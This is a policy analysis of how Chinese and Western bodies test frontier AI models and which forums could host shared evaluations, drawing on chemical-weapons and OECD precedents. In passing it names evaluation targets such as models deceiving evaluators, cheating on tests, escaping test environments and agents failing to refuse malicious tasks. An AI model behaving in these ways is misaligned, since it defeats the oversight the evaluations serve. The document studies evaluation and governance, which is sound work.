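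The main weakness is that CAICT usually leaves out the models' names. A buyer who knew that two of 15 models were high risk, but not which two, would still have a 13% chance of picking one of them at random. CAICT also reported a "200% surge" in harmful content from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model when testers tried to provoke it. That means the rate tripled, but a rise from 1% to 3% would matter much less than one from 20% to 60%.

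CAICT also has a different idea of safety from the Western institutes. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and CAICT's tests have covered "public order and morality" as well as violent content and gender bias. When it tested DeepSeek R1 with the Chinese company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the model's reasoning involved sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content security risk. If those categories included politics, CAICT may have been worried about R1 straying from the Communist Party's views, whereas CAISI criticised DeepSeek's models for repeating them.

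CAICT's tests are moving closer to those of the Western institutes. The second version of its benchmark, released in February 2026, added tests for deception, loss of control, and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests of AI agents. But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these areas. Its first results of the year covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents produced little harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

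### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the Chinese work that most closely resembles that of CAISI and UK AISI. Its July 2025 assessment, about 100 pages long, covered leading Chinese and Western models and used a framework the laboratory developed with Concordia AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Clark had little reason to flatter the study.

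The laboratory ran its tests with UK AISI's Inspect software, according to AI Frontiers. A state-backed Chinese institution was thus willing to use a British government tool, though it might not accept a British result. The shared software also means a British evaluator could probably rerun the Chinese tests fairly easily, at least on open-weight models.

Like other outsiders, the laboratory could probably test only the public versions of closed American models. Its scores for these models are therefore more useful for measuring what an ordinary customer could get than for checking CAISI's findings.

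The laboratory had experience with evaluation before the 2025 study. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform, and built SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons as well as manipulation. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest's 2024 IAPS survey of the candidates, recommended the laboratory for both technical research and international cooperation.

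It is not a neutral tester, though, because the government backs it and its main purpose is to support China's AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs. People in Washington who doubted its results could cite that purpose, much as people in Beijing could cite CAISI's duty to protect American dominance.

### BAAI and the Beijing institute

BAAI develops advanced AI and has done some safety evaluations, but it is better known for bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

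American organisations would find that harder, because the US government put BAAI on the Entity List in March 2025. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but it is unclear exactly what it allows in a technical field like AI. An American evaluator might reasonably wonder whether it could legally send BAAI test tools. This uncertainty could affect work with CnAISDA too, since BAAI is a member. Another member, CCID, has provided testing services to the military industry, which might put off some Western governments.

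The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, is easy to confuse with CnAISDA. Its director, Zeng Yi, is one of CnAISDA's leading figures, but his institute was not on the coalition's founding list. It works much like an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing and appears to evaluate Chinese models. It has also released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in 2024, before CnAISDA existed, and another early website used CnAISDA's Chinese name. A foreign institute should check which organization it is dealing with before it signs anything with a Chinese "AI safety institute".

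Some useful testing happens outside these official bodies. Researchers at Peking University found that the harmless phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree" could make DeepSeek R1 reason endlessly. A Chinese cybersecurity platform covered the finding, so Chinese researchers can sometimes publish embarrassing flaws in a named Chinese model. Concordia AI runs its own risk monitoring platform and announced in *AI Safety in China* in August 2026 that risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia is a useful technical partner, but it can't make commitments for the Chinese government.

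### What companies must do before and after launch

Chinese law requires more than American law, but most of its requirements concern services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Before launch, a company may have to complete a security assessment and file its service with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the filing system, the main clearance process for generative AI. After launch, the company must control what its service produces, protect users and label AI-generated content. The rules also cover training, including how the company handles and labels the data, according to Poe Zhao, the analyst interviewed in The Indian Express.

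Singer and colleagues write that the assessments under China's 2023 rules focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. The checks were not designed mainly to test whether a model can attack a network or help make a weapon. TC260's technical standard for testing generative AI covered bias, privacy and political control. An early version also mentioned long-term risks such as deception and biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard based on it did not. In July 2026, two research groups found that China had increasingly built political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI, according to *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the advocacy group HRIC.

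A Chinese official could truthfully say that a chatbot had passed a government assessment before launch, but CAISI would learn very little from that about the chatbot's hacking ability. CAISI's hacking score would be just as little help to the CAC in judging whether the chatbot follows China's content rules.

The rules also have a gap for open-weight models. Zhao points out that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A Chinese developer that published a powerful model without running its own chatbot might therefore not need the usual clearance. Foreign institutes can test these models without asking permission, so CAISI or UK AISI could occasionally be the first government body to test a Chinese model.

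In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. It says the state will improve risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight, according to AI Safety in China. The article could become the legal basis for testing for more serious dangers, but by itself it only states what the government intends to do.

### Why Framework 3.0 is only guidance

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closest to describing the dangers that Western institutes study. The second version, issued in September 2025, covered loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also introduced a system for grading risks. Version 3.0, issued in September 2026, adds risks from models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training.

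A developer that skipped these checks would not be breaking the law for that reason alone. TC260 issued the framework as guidance, and a company's legal duties come from binding rules such as the 2023 measures on generative AI services.

Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, says China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. According to ChinAI's summary of her view, oversight relies largely on researchers behaving ethically and telling the government about problems in time. American law doesn't require regular red-teaming either, so neither government could promise the other a test that its companies are already required to take.

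The framework is still useful to a foreign negotiator because it shows which risks a Chinese standards body already recognises. A negotiator who proposes studying models that deceive their evaluators could quote China's own guidance instead of an American list of risks. TC260's guidance can also gain authority over time. For example, TC260 began turning its technical standard for generative AI into a national standard.

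### Choosing a counterpart

In both the US and China, most people who know how to test advanced models lack the power to make decisions about them. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". The first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, brought together diplomats and White House officials with little technical expertise, and it did not continue under the next American president.

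The table compares the main Chinese candidates, along with the CAC, CAISI and UK AISI.

| Body | Authority to commit | Technical skill | Independence | Freedom to share results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Can speak for China, but probably can't bind ministries or companies | Relies on its members | State-backed coalition | Can host exchanges, but has no test results of its own |
| CAICT | Can test and certify models that companies submit | Regular tests of content and code; newer to extreme risks | Under the ministry responsible for industrial policy | Publishes results, but usually without models' names |
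| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its director leads work on standards, but it has no regulatory power | Strongest published work on extreme risks | State-backed, with a mission to support industry | Has published tests of Chinese and Western models |
| BAAI | No known regulatory power | Builds advanced AI; some safety evaluation | State-backed developer | Entity List discourages exchanges with Americans |
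| Beijing-AISI | Limited to a city-level role | Appears to evaluate Chinese models | Linked to the state's Academy of Sciences | Has released a security tool |
| CAC | Can hold up the launch of a public AI service | Relies on other technical bodies | Regulator close to the propaganda system | No known exchange of test results |
| CAISI | Can't block a release or compel a company to cooperate | Strong, with access to closed American models | Part of the US Commerce Department | Reportedly told to pause public reports; some US tests are classified |
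| UK AISI | Depends on voluntary access | Strong, with a large staff | Government body that relies on companies for access | Publishes widely, but outsiders can't check all its tests |

None of these bodies is independent of its government. Some are more independent of AI developers than others, which may matter more for judging whether a particular model is dangerous. CAICT, for example, doesn't sell models, but it belongs to a ministry that wants the industry to succeed, and it needs companies to volunteer for its tests.

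The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best choice for a first technical exchange. It studies the relevant risks, has tested foreign models and already uses Inspect. UK AISI could propose that both institutes run the same test on GLM-5.2 and compare their scores and settings. Neither would need an unreleased model or permission from Z.ai, although the laboratory would probably still want approval from higher authorities. UK AISI has contacted Chinese organisations before, but according to Asia Society, CAISI had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by mid-2026.

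CAICT would be a better partner for testing many Chinese companies' models in the same way. Before agreeing, a foreign institute should ask whether it will see the models' names and the underlying scores. Without them, it could not check the results or use them to warn its government about a specific model.

CnAISDA can invite the right people and give a meeting official standing, and it may one day represent China in the Network. But besides CnAISDA's approval, a foreign government that wanted early access to a Chinese model would need an agreement with the developer and, in practice, permission from a powerful part of the Chinese government. The CAC is one possibility, but its director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, so he might care more about what a model says about politics than about whether it can break into computer systems. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs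 could negotiate an agreement, but it would depend on outside experts for technical details and can't give orders to the other ministries involved.

China would have similar trouble finding a single American counterpart. CAISI has much of the US government's expertise in testing, but the June 2026 order puts national security agencies in charge of a classified test of cyber abilities. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. A Chinese evaluator could get a full explanation of CAISI's public benchmarks without learning anything about either programme.

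The dialogue could push China to give a few members of CnAISDA more authority over testing, which Asia Society would welcome. For now, a useful Chinese delegation would need at least one person who can explain how a test works and another who can get a ministry to act on it. Zeng Yi or Zhou Bowen could fill the first role, but it is much less clear who could fill the second.

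## Which forum could host shared evaluation

Chinese and Western testers who wanted to work together would need a forum. Four exist, at least on paper: the Network, China's new organisation WAICO, the AI bodies of the United Nations, and the dialogue that the United States and China agreed to hold in September 2026. The Network includes most of the official testers, but China is not a member. China does belong to WAICO, which has no major Western democracy among its members. The UN includes nearly every country but has no laboratory. The dialogue is limited to the United States and China, which have the strongest models.

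| Forum | Who is in it | Mandate on testing | Who pays | Who could block a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Writes guidance and runs joint tests, but certifies nothing | Mainly the members' own institutes | No formal procedure in 2024; any institute can withhold its own work |
| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China | Technical standards; official summaries don't mention testing | Not in the official summaries | Not in the official summaries |
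| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Reviews existing research | No known testing budget | Governments can withhold data, but the experts write the report |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Discussion | No known testing budget | Has no results to block |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | An exchange of testing practices, according to Washington | Presumably each side pays its own costs | Either government |

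### Admitting China to the Network

The institutes could admit China to their Network. Shortly before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested how to do this by degrees, with three tiers of membership. Core members would be countries with an established institute, and they would vote, lead working groups and see everything the members share. Associate members would join working groups and see some of the shared material, but would not vote. Observers, which could be universities, companies or individual experts, would help with particular projects and have no formal part in decisions.

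Under this scheme the Chinese government could become an associate. Britain did something similar at the Bletchley summit in 2023, when it invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. Alternatively, the Network could leave the government out and invite Chinese institutions as observers. Adan and colleagues' candidates include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

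A lighter option is to invite a Chinese laboratory as a technical guest for a single project. Adan and colleagues think short projects suit this kind of experiment because any dispute would end with the project. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory could join the Network's next multilingual test of an open-weight model without anyone having to decide whether China was a member.

The case for admitting China to the Network is that China builds some of the most advanced models, and that dangers such as autonomous cyberattacks cross borders. If the Network writes its guidance without China, companies that sell in both markets may have to pass two sets of tests. A larger membership would also make it harder to dismiss the Network as a club of American allies.

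One argument against admitting China to the Network is that members could end up sharing less information. Institutes may not want rivals to see their elicitation techniques, since a technique that brings out more of a model's ability can also help someone build a more capable system. Some results bear on national security, and governments may share those only with close intelligence partners. Companies give CAISI and UK AISI access voluntarily, and Adan and colleagues warn that they might offer less if they knew the results would be shared more widely.

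That is a serious drawback of full membership, but it hardly matters when a guest works on a model that anyone can download.

China might also gain less from a seat than it expects. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing unreleased models across the Network, even among existing members, partly because the companies would probably rather deal directly with the American and British institutes. A seat would therefore do nothing about unequal access, which is China's best objection. It would help more with methods, because Chinese researchers could debate the Network's guidance before it was published. But as an associate, China would rank below Kenya, which Beijing might well find insulting.

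The lack of a vote may matter less than it seems. In 2024 the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and Adan and colleagues described it as more a gathering of institutes than an organisation. In such a body, participants who bring good data can have a lot of influence. Adan and colleagues also advised the Network to stay out of the question of how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on values as well as evidence. China would probably mind being outvoted on that question more than on any other.

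The United States is the bigger obstacle, since CAISI takes part in the Network partly to counter authoritarian influence. Adan and colleagues also suggested a small secretariat with permanent seats for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the United States and Britain, and rotating seats for the other members. That would be a sensible way to keep the work going, but Beijing would see it as American control. China might not even qualify for a permanent seat, since CnAISDA doesn't test models itself.

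### WAICO

As WAICO's founder, China doesn't need anyone's permission to join. The organisation is also independent of the UN. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes "international cooperation and global governance" on AI.

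The ministry reports that 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026, but names only Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia besides China. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an intergovernmental communications body of former Soviet states, adds Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Caixin Global (2026) adds Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia and Venezuela.

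Unofficial lists of WAICO's founders need checking. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* puts Iran among the 29 countries that signed on 16 July, but Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that Iran signed on 31 July. Brunei, Georgia, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the same day, and Dominica signed the day before. These eight bring the total to 37. On 9 November a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), so one more country must have signed by then.

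It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), making China the first country to do so. The Russian government has since accepted it and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian news agency Tatar-inform. Another Russian site, Klerk.ru, reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree. A treaty of this kind usually needs a set number of ratifications before it takes effect, so the date may refer only to the decree. The Chinese spokesperson was still talking about setting the organisation up.

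RCC lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru adds joint research and education projects, and help with aligning national AI strategies. Neither summary mentions testing models, how members vote or who pays. Klerk.ru reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement. Anyone who wants WAICO to host an evaluation should first read the agreement's articles on voting and funding.

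Those articles could determine whether WAICO's results are worth having. If its 38 signatories all became members and all had to agree before WAICO published a finding, China or Belarus could block a report that a Chinese model gives away passwords. If a simple majority were enough, 20 members could publish it over China's objection. If China paid for most of the testing, sceptics in Washington could also question WAICO's independence, as sceptics in Beijing can question CAISI's.

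Standards work could still bring WAICO close to testing, because a technical standard often includes a procedure for checking whether a product meets it. WAICO could adopt a common procedure for a hacking test without running the test itself. At the Shanghai conference where WAICO made its debut, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for mutually recognised standards that cover model testing, according to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's site. He seems to have been talking about AI governance in general, not assigning WAICO a role.

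WAICO fits developing countries' interests better than the Network does. Its spokesmen in Beijing promise practical cooperation with the Global South. *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral, 2026) describes a study that compared WAICO with 15 other AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work. If WAICO members asked for tests in Swahili or Vietnamese, the request would at least be a normal one there.

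WAICO would have the same trouble evaluating closed American models as any Chinese laboratory. CAISI is very unlikely to share its tests for biological weapons with an organisation whose signatories include Russia and Iran. The results might also be of little use outside the organisation. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) warns that an audit one bloc accepts may not count in another. A Brazilian company could pass a WAICO test and still have to take a different one before selling to a European hospital.

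### The UN's panel and dialogue

Every country in both blocs already belongs to the United Nations. In September 2024 its General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. In August 2025 it adopted, without a vote, resolution 79/325, which set out how the two would work. But the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. China and many American allies voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against.

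The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and writes an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. It has no mandate to run tests and cannot require a company or an institute to hand over a model. It could compare CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 with one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and explain why they differ, but it could not resolve the difference by testing the model itself.

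A review like that could still change how China treats Western results. Chinese officials can easily dismiss a CAISI report as an adversary's work. They would find it more awkward to dismiss the same finding in a report from a panel they voted for, especially since its members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives.

The panel has two weaknesses as a judge of evaluations. First, it reports annually, which is slow for this subject. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, and a report published a year after that model's release would describe something most buyers had already replaced. Second, nearly all the official results for closed American models with their safeguards off come from CAISI and UK AISI. The panel would have to leave those results out or lend the UN's authority to numbers that its own members couldn't check.

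The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is less suited to technical work. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Tehran Times reports that Iran used the meeting to propose a regional AI academy, a fund for start-ups and a digital free zone. Delegates at a two-day meeting this broad won't debate details such as token budgets. But governments without their own test equipment could use the Dialogue to object to a proposed method before richer countries adopted it.

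Adan and colleagues argued in 2024 that the Network could offer UN bodies expertise and faster work, in exchange for some of the legitimacy it lacks. This seems right, but the exchange needs American cooperation, and the United States voted against the panel.

### The US-China dialogue

Two governments can move faster than the UN's 193 member states. At their Washington summit in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the summit, Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

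An incident channel can work even if neither side trusts the other's tests. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones are bad enough to pass on. If a runaway agent shut down a hospital in Wuhan, China would not need a CAISI evaluation to know that the agent was dangerous. A test before release concerns harm that hasn't happened yet, so the other side has to trust the tester.

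On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the US and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that their interests would not always coincide.

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global AI regulation, which limits what shared evaluation could lead to. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management. Xi used the summit to urge the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety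 and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Trump's speech doesn't contradict Bessent's plan, because exchanging methods for testing models doesn't regulate anyone. But an agreement that stopped a company from releasing a model because it failed a shared test would be very hard to reconcile with what Trump said.

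It isn't clear that the exchange on testing has begun. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report of that interview, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention testing, but it quotes Bessent calling Chinese models "dangerous" and saying attackers were using them.

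That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. CAISI is part of that department, so the Chinese would be learning how to test models from the same department that had just restricted their access to chips they could use for testing.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but expectations are modest. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content if each government began to explain how it sees the risks. Triolo suggests that the existing safety institutes could staff the incident channel. CAISI would then finally have regular contact with a Chinese counterpart,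 which might do more for shared testing than a mention in a summit statement.

### Exchanging methods and accepting results

Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods, but he didn't say that either would accept the other's results. Accepting a result means relying on a test that somebody else ran, and exchanging methods doesn't automatically lead to that. For example, CAISI could explain to the Shanghai AI Laboratory how it sets token budgets and catches a model that cheats. The laboratory could then use these methods in its own tests and still ignore every score CAISI publishes.

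Even a perfect exchange of methods wouldn't guarantee that the results matched. Suppose both laboratories test a model that completes a simulated attack one time in ten. They use the same software and the same settings, and each makes ten attempts. Each then has about a 35% chance of seeing no success at all, so the chance that one laboratory sees a success and the other doesn't is

2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 45%

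One side would report that the model can take over the network and the other that it can't, and each might suspect the other of cheating. If each side made 50 attempts, the chance of conflicting reports would fall to about 1%. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the number of attempts and what they may conclude from them, as well as on the software.

Both governments also have reasons to hold back the most useful information. Adan and colleagues list several things that institutes can share at little risk, such as which models they test and what for, the software they use, and how they define an incident. Much of this is already public, including UK AISI's Inspect. They list elicitation techniques among the things an institute might prefer to keep private, and these techniques explain many of the differences between testers' scores. Even a smooth exchange could therefore leave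 Chinese officials unable to explain why CAISI's score was higher than theirs.

Exchanging methods is still worthwhile because it lets each side earn trust. If CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory applied an agreed method to five open-weight models and got matching scores for all five, Chinese officials would have good reason to believe CAISI's score for a sixth. They would have less reason to believe its score for a closed model, because CAISI would be testing a version the Chinese side had never seen.

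### Which forum suits which kind of acceptance

The UN panel is the best choice for the lowest degree of acceptance, where a government simply does not dispute a result. The panel does not ask states to hand over models or change laws, and a finding that had been through its review would be harder to call propaganda.

Developing countries that want evaluation results to guide their AI purchases don't need to wait for a single forum. Kenya can get British methods through the Network, and Brazil may one day get Chinese ones through WAICO. The Network and WAICO could each test the same models and publish the scores without the other's permission.

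Only the US and Chinese governments can negotiate access to models in each other's countries, because each would want something in return and each can stop its own companies from cooperating. If a Chinese laboratory ever gets supervised access to a closed American model, or CAISI gets an unreleased Chinese one, the agreement will almost certainly be bilateral, even if a third country provides the room and the computers.

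No forum can currently make a test result binding. The Network's guidance is voluntary, the UN panel only issues reports, and WAICO may not legally exist yet. The two presidents' understanding on military decisions shows that they can agree on a principle, but establishing whether a human was involved in launching an attack does not require a test.

A bilateral arrangement could largely meet China's objections. Chinese experts would help choose the tests, so the US would no longer define the methods alone. Each government could insist on equal treatment. The two governments could also keep the results confidential, so that a member of Congress couldn't cite a Chinese company's poor score as a reason to ban it.

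These same features would make things worse for developing countries, which would have no say in the tests and would not see the results. Secrecy would be hard to bargain away, because Triolo told VOA that the incident channel will last only if it protects sensitive information, and the same must be true of any exchange about dangerous abilities. In May, Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its AI talks with China and "then roll those out to the world", as The Daily Signal reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Adding some Chinese practices would please Beijing, but countries such as Kenya would then be getting rules from two foreign capitals instead of one.

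A result endorsed by both the United States and China would be unusually believable, except where their interests align. Both countries sell AI abroad, and neither would lose much if a shared test left out Hausa or was lenient about a flaw that American and Chinese models share. If the two governments jointly declared their chatbots safe for Nigerian clinics, Nigeria would have good reason to want them tested independently.

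Governments could get around this by dividing the work by subject. The United States and China could develop tests for cyberattacks and weapons together, since most other governments couldn't safely hold the test questions, and publish what they find about open-weight models. Tests of language, medical advice and local harms don't need to be secret and should go to forums where developing countries have seats. The Network has already run a joint test in several languages, and WAICO could repeat it with its own speakers and compare the scores.

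## When states have accepted or refused tests done by others

Governments already rely on foreign tests in other fields. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples to laboratories in rival states. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, accept each other's chemical safety data. For decades, most of the world relied mainly on the US aviation regulator to judge whether Boeing's aircraft were safe, until the 737 MAX crashed twice.

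### The laboratories that test for chemical weapons

The OPCW, based in The Hague, checks that its 193 member states comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons. It has its own laboratory, but it sends samples from investigations to national laboratories that have passed its tests. By March 2026 it had designated 29 of them in 24 countries to analyse environmental samples, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). Many belong to armed forces or defence ministries. China has two, one at a chemical defence institute and one at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Russia and the United States also have two each, Iran, Pakistan and Brazil have one each, and no African country has any.

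To qualify, a laboratory must be accredited under an international quality standard and have entered at least three of the OPCW's last five proficiency tests. Its three latest grades must be all As, or two As and a B. It normally has to take a test every year to keep its place. Four laboratories were under suspension in March 2026, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, judging by their grades. Japan is a close American ally, so its laboratory's apparent suspension is some evidence that the rule applies to everyone.

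In a proficiency test, one laboratory helps prepare samples containing chemicals linked to weapons, participants try to identify the chemicals, and another laboratory helps mark the reports. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American laboratories, get six samples and have 15 days to analyse them, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. The test that ended in March 2026 used seven chemicals, including a precursor of mustard gas. A South Korean laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped mark the results. The OPCW (2026) reported that both Chinese laboratories got an A, as did laboratories from Russia, Iran, Britain and the United States.

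A laboratory must give the right answers and support them with data. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data weren't good enough to support any of them. Participants had two weeks to comment on a preliminary evaluation and say whether they accepted their grades. Any laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can enter another test.

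Rival states also help evaluate each other's laboratories. The OPCW (2025) tentatively chose a Chinese laboratory to help evaluate its spring 2026 test and the American laboratory Lawrence Livermore to help evaluate the autumn test. For a separate biomedical test in 2026, it planned for Britain's Porton Down laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results. AI has no similar arrangement, and CAISI has no known plans to take a test evaluated in China.

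Laboratories in any member state can apply for designation. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, it offers beginners a preliminary competency test and pairs them with experienced laboratories for training. Nigerian and South African laboratories got Bs in the test that ended in March. Kenya's government chemists took part as an ungraded trial and correctly identified three of the seven chemicals. African laboratories may therefore join the list, which now has none.

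### What happens to a real sample

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country under inspection check the inspectors' work. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the country's representatives can watch the inspection and keep part of each sample or take a duplicate. They normally collect the samples themselves while the inspectors watch. If a sample has to be analyzed elsewhere, the OPCW must use at least two designated laboratories. The final report has to describe the laboratories' equipment and methods, and the country can attach its own comments.

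If two laboratories each had a 5% chance of wrongly finding sarin, a nerve agent, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in 400 cases (0.05² = 0.0025). The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories examined a particular sample, so a government can't easily dismiss a result because of a laboratory's nationality, but it also can't reassure its public that a friendly laboratory took part.

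### Why Russia and Syria disputed the findings anyway

In 2020 an OPCW investigation found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. Syria and its ally Russia rejected the finding. Inspectors often couldn't reach attack sites during the war, so they relied partly on samples and witnesses supplied by others. Russia and Syria argued that nobody could vouch for how those samples had been collected and handled. Russia also argued that the OPCW had no right to say who was responsible for an attack, a power its members had given it in a divided vote in 2018.

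The first of these complaints is about credibility and the second is about legitimacy. Proficiency tests can't settle either, because they show only that a laboratory can find sarin in a sample, not where the sample came from or who dropped the bomb.

Russia also disputed findings about the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance, BZ. The OPCW replied that a related chemical had been in a control sample it prepared to check the laboratories' work. Russia had asked for a joint investigation, but the OPCW's executive council voted it down. Since Britain was accusing Russia of the poisoning, Russia might well have rejected the result even if its own scientists had tested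 the samples.

In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote. China, Russia, Iran and Syria were among those who voted against the suspension, and 34 countries abstained, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. China opposed the penalty even though it was based partly on findings from a system that included two Chinese laboratories. Its vote doesn't show that it thought the chemistry was wrong.

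The dispute with Syria eased only after its government changed. President Bashar Assad fell in 2024, and the new authorities opened undeclared sites to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets left over from his rule, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). This shows that Assad's government had not declared all its weapons, though it doesn't prove who attacked Latamenah. The OPCW's executive council restored Syria's voting rights that July. It acted by consensus and cited a "significant change in circumstances", the German broadcaster DW reported.

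Formally, the treaty reaches the highest degree of acceptance, because its members agreed in advance to inspections and to possible penalties for violations. But Assad's government disputed the findings and so did not reach even the lowest degree. The system worked better among countries that weren't accused. Shared methods, laboratories in many countries and the right to keep duplicate samples made its results credible enough that 87 of those countries voted for an unprecedented penalty.

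### Accepting foreign data on chemical safety

The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system covers more ordinary chemicals. Before a company can sell a new pesticide, regulators want to know how toxic it is. If ten countries each demanded their own study, the company would pay for the same work ten times and use ten times as many animals. Under a 1981 decision, OECD members must accept a safety study from another member if the study followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice.

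The guidelines set the method, such as how long to expose fish to a chemical and what to measure. Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory does the work. The laboratory must write a plan before the study starts, put one person in charge, keep the raw data and have staff who didn't take part in the study check it. These rules matter because the company usually runs the study in its own laboratory or pays another one to do it. The United States introduced similar rules in the 1970s after investigators found badly run and fabricated studies.

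Because laboratories are inspected, governments don't need to repeat their studies. Each participating government has an authority that visits laboratories and audits finished studies, and officials from other countries evaluate whether that authority is strict enough. A laboratory in Hyderabad therefore has to satisfy only India's inspectors. If a German regulator doubts one of the laboratory's studies, the regulator can ask the Indian authority to investigate.

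Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have done so. A new participant starts provisionally and accepts other countries' data while they examine its inspection programme. Once the programme passes, they have to accept its data too.

This arrangement gives India a commercial reason to meet the standard, because its laboratories can then sell studies to companies around the world. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and companies more than €300 million a year. Kenya and Indonesia don't appear to have joined. A country with few laboratories able to do such studies gains much less from other countries' promise to accept its data.

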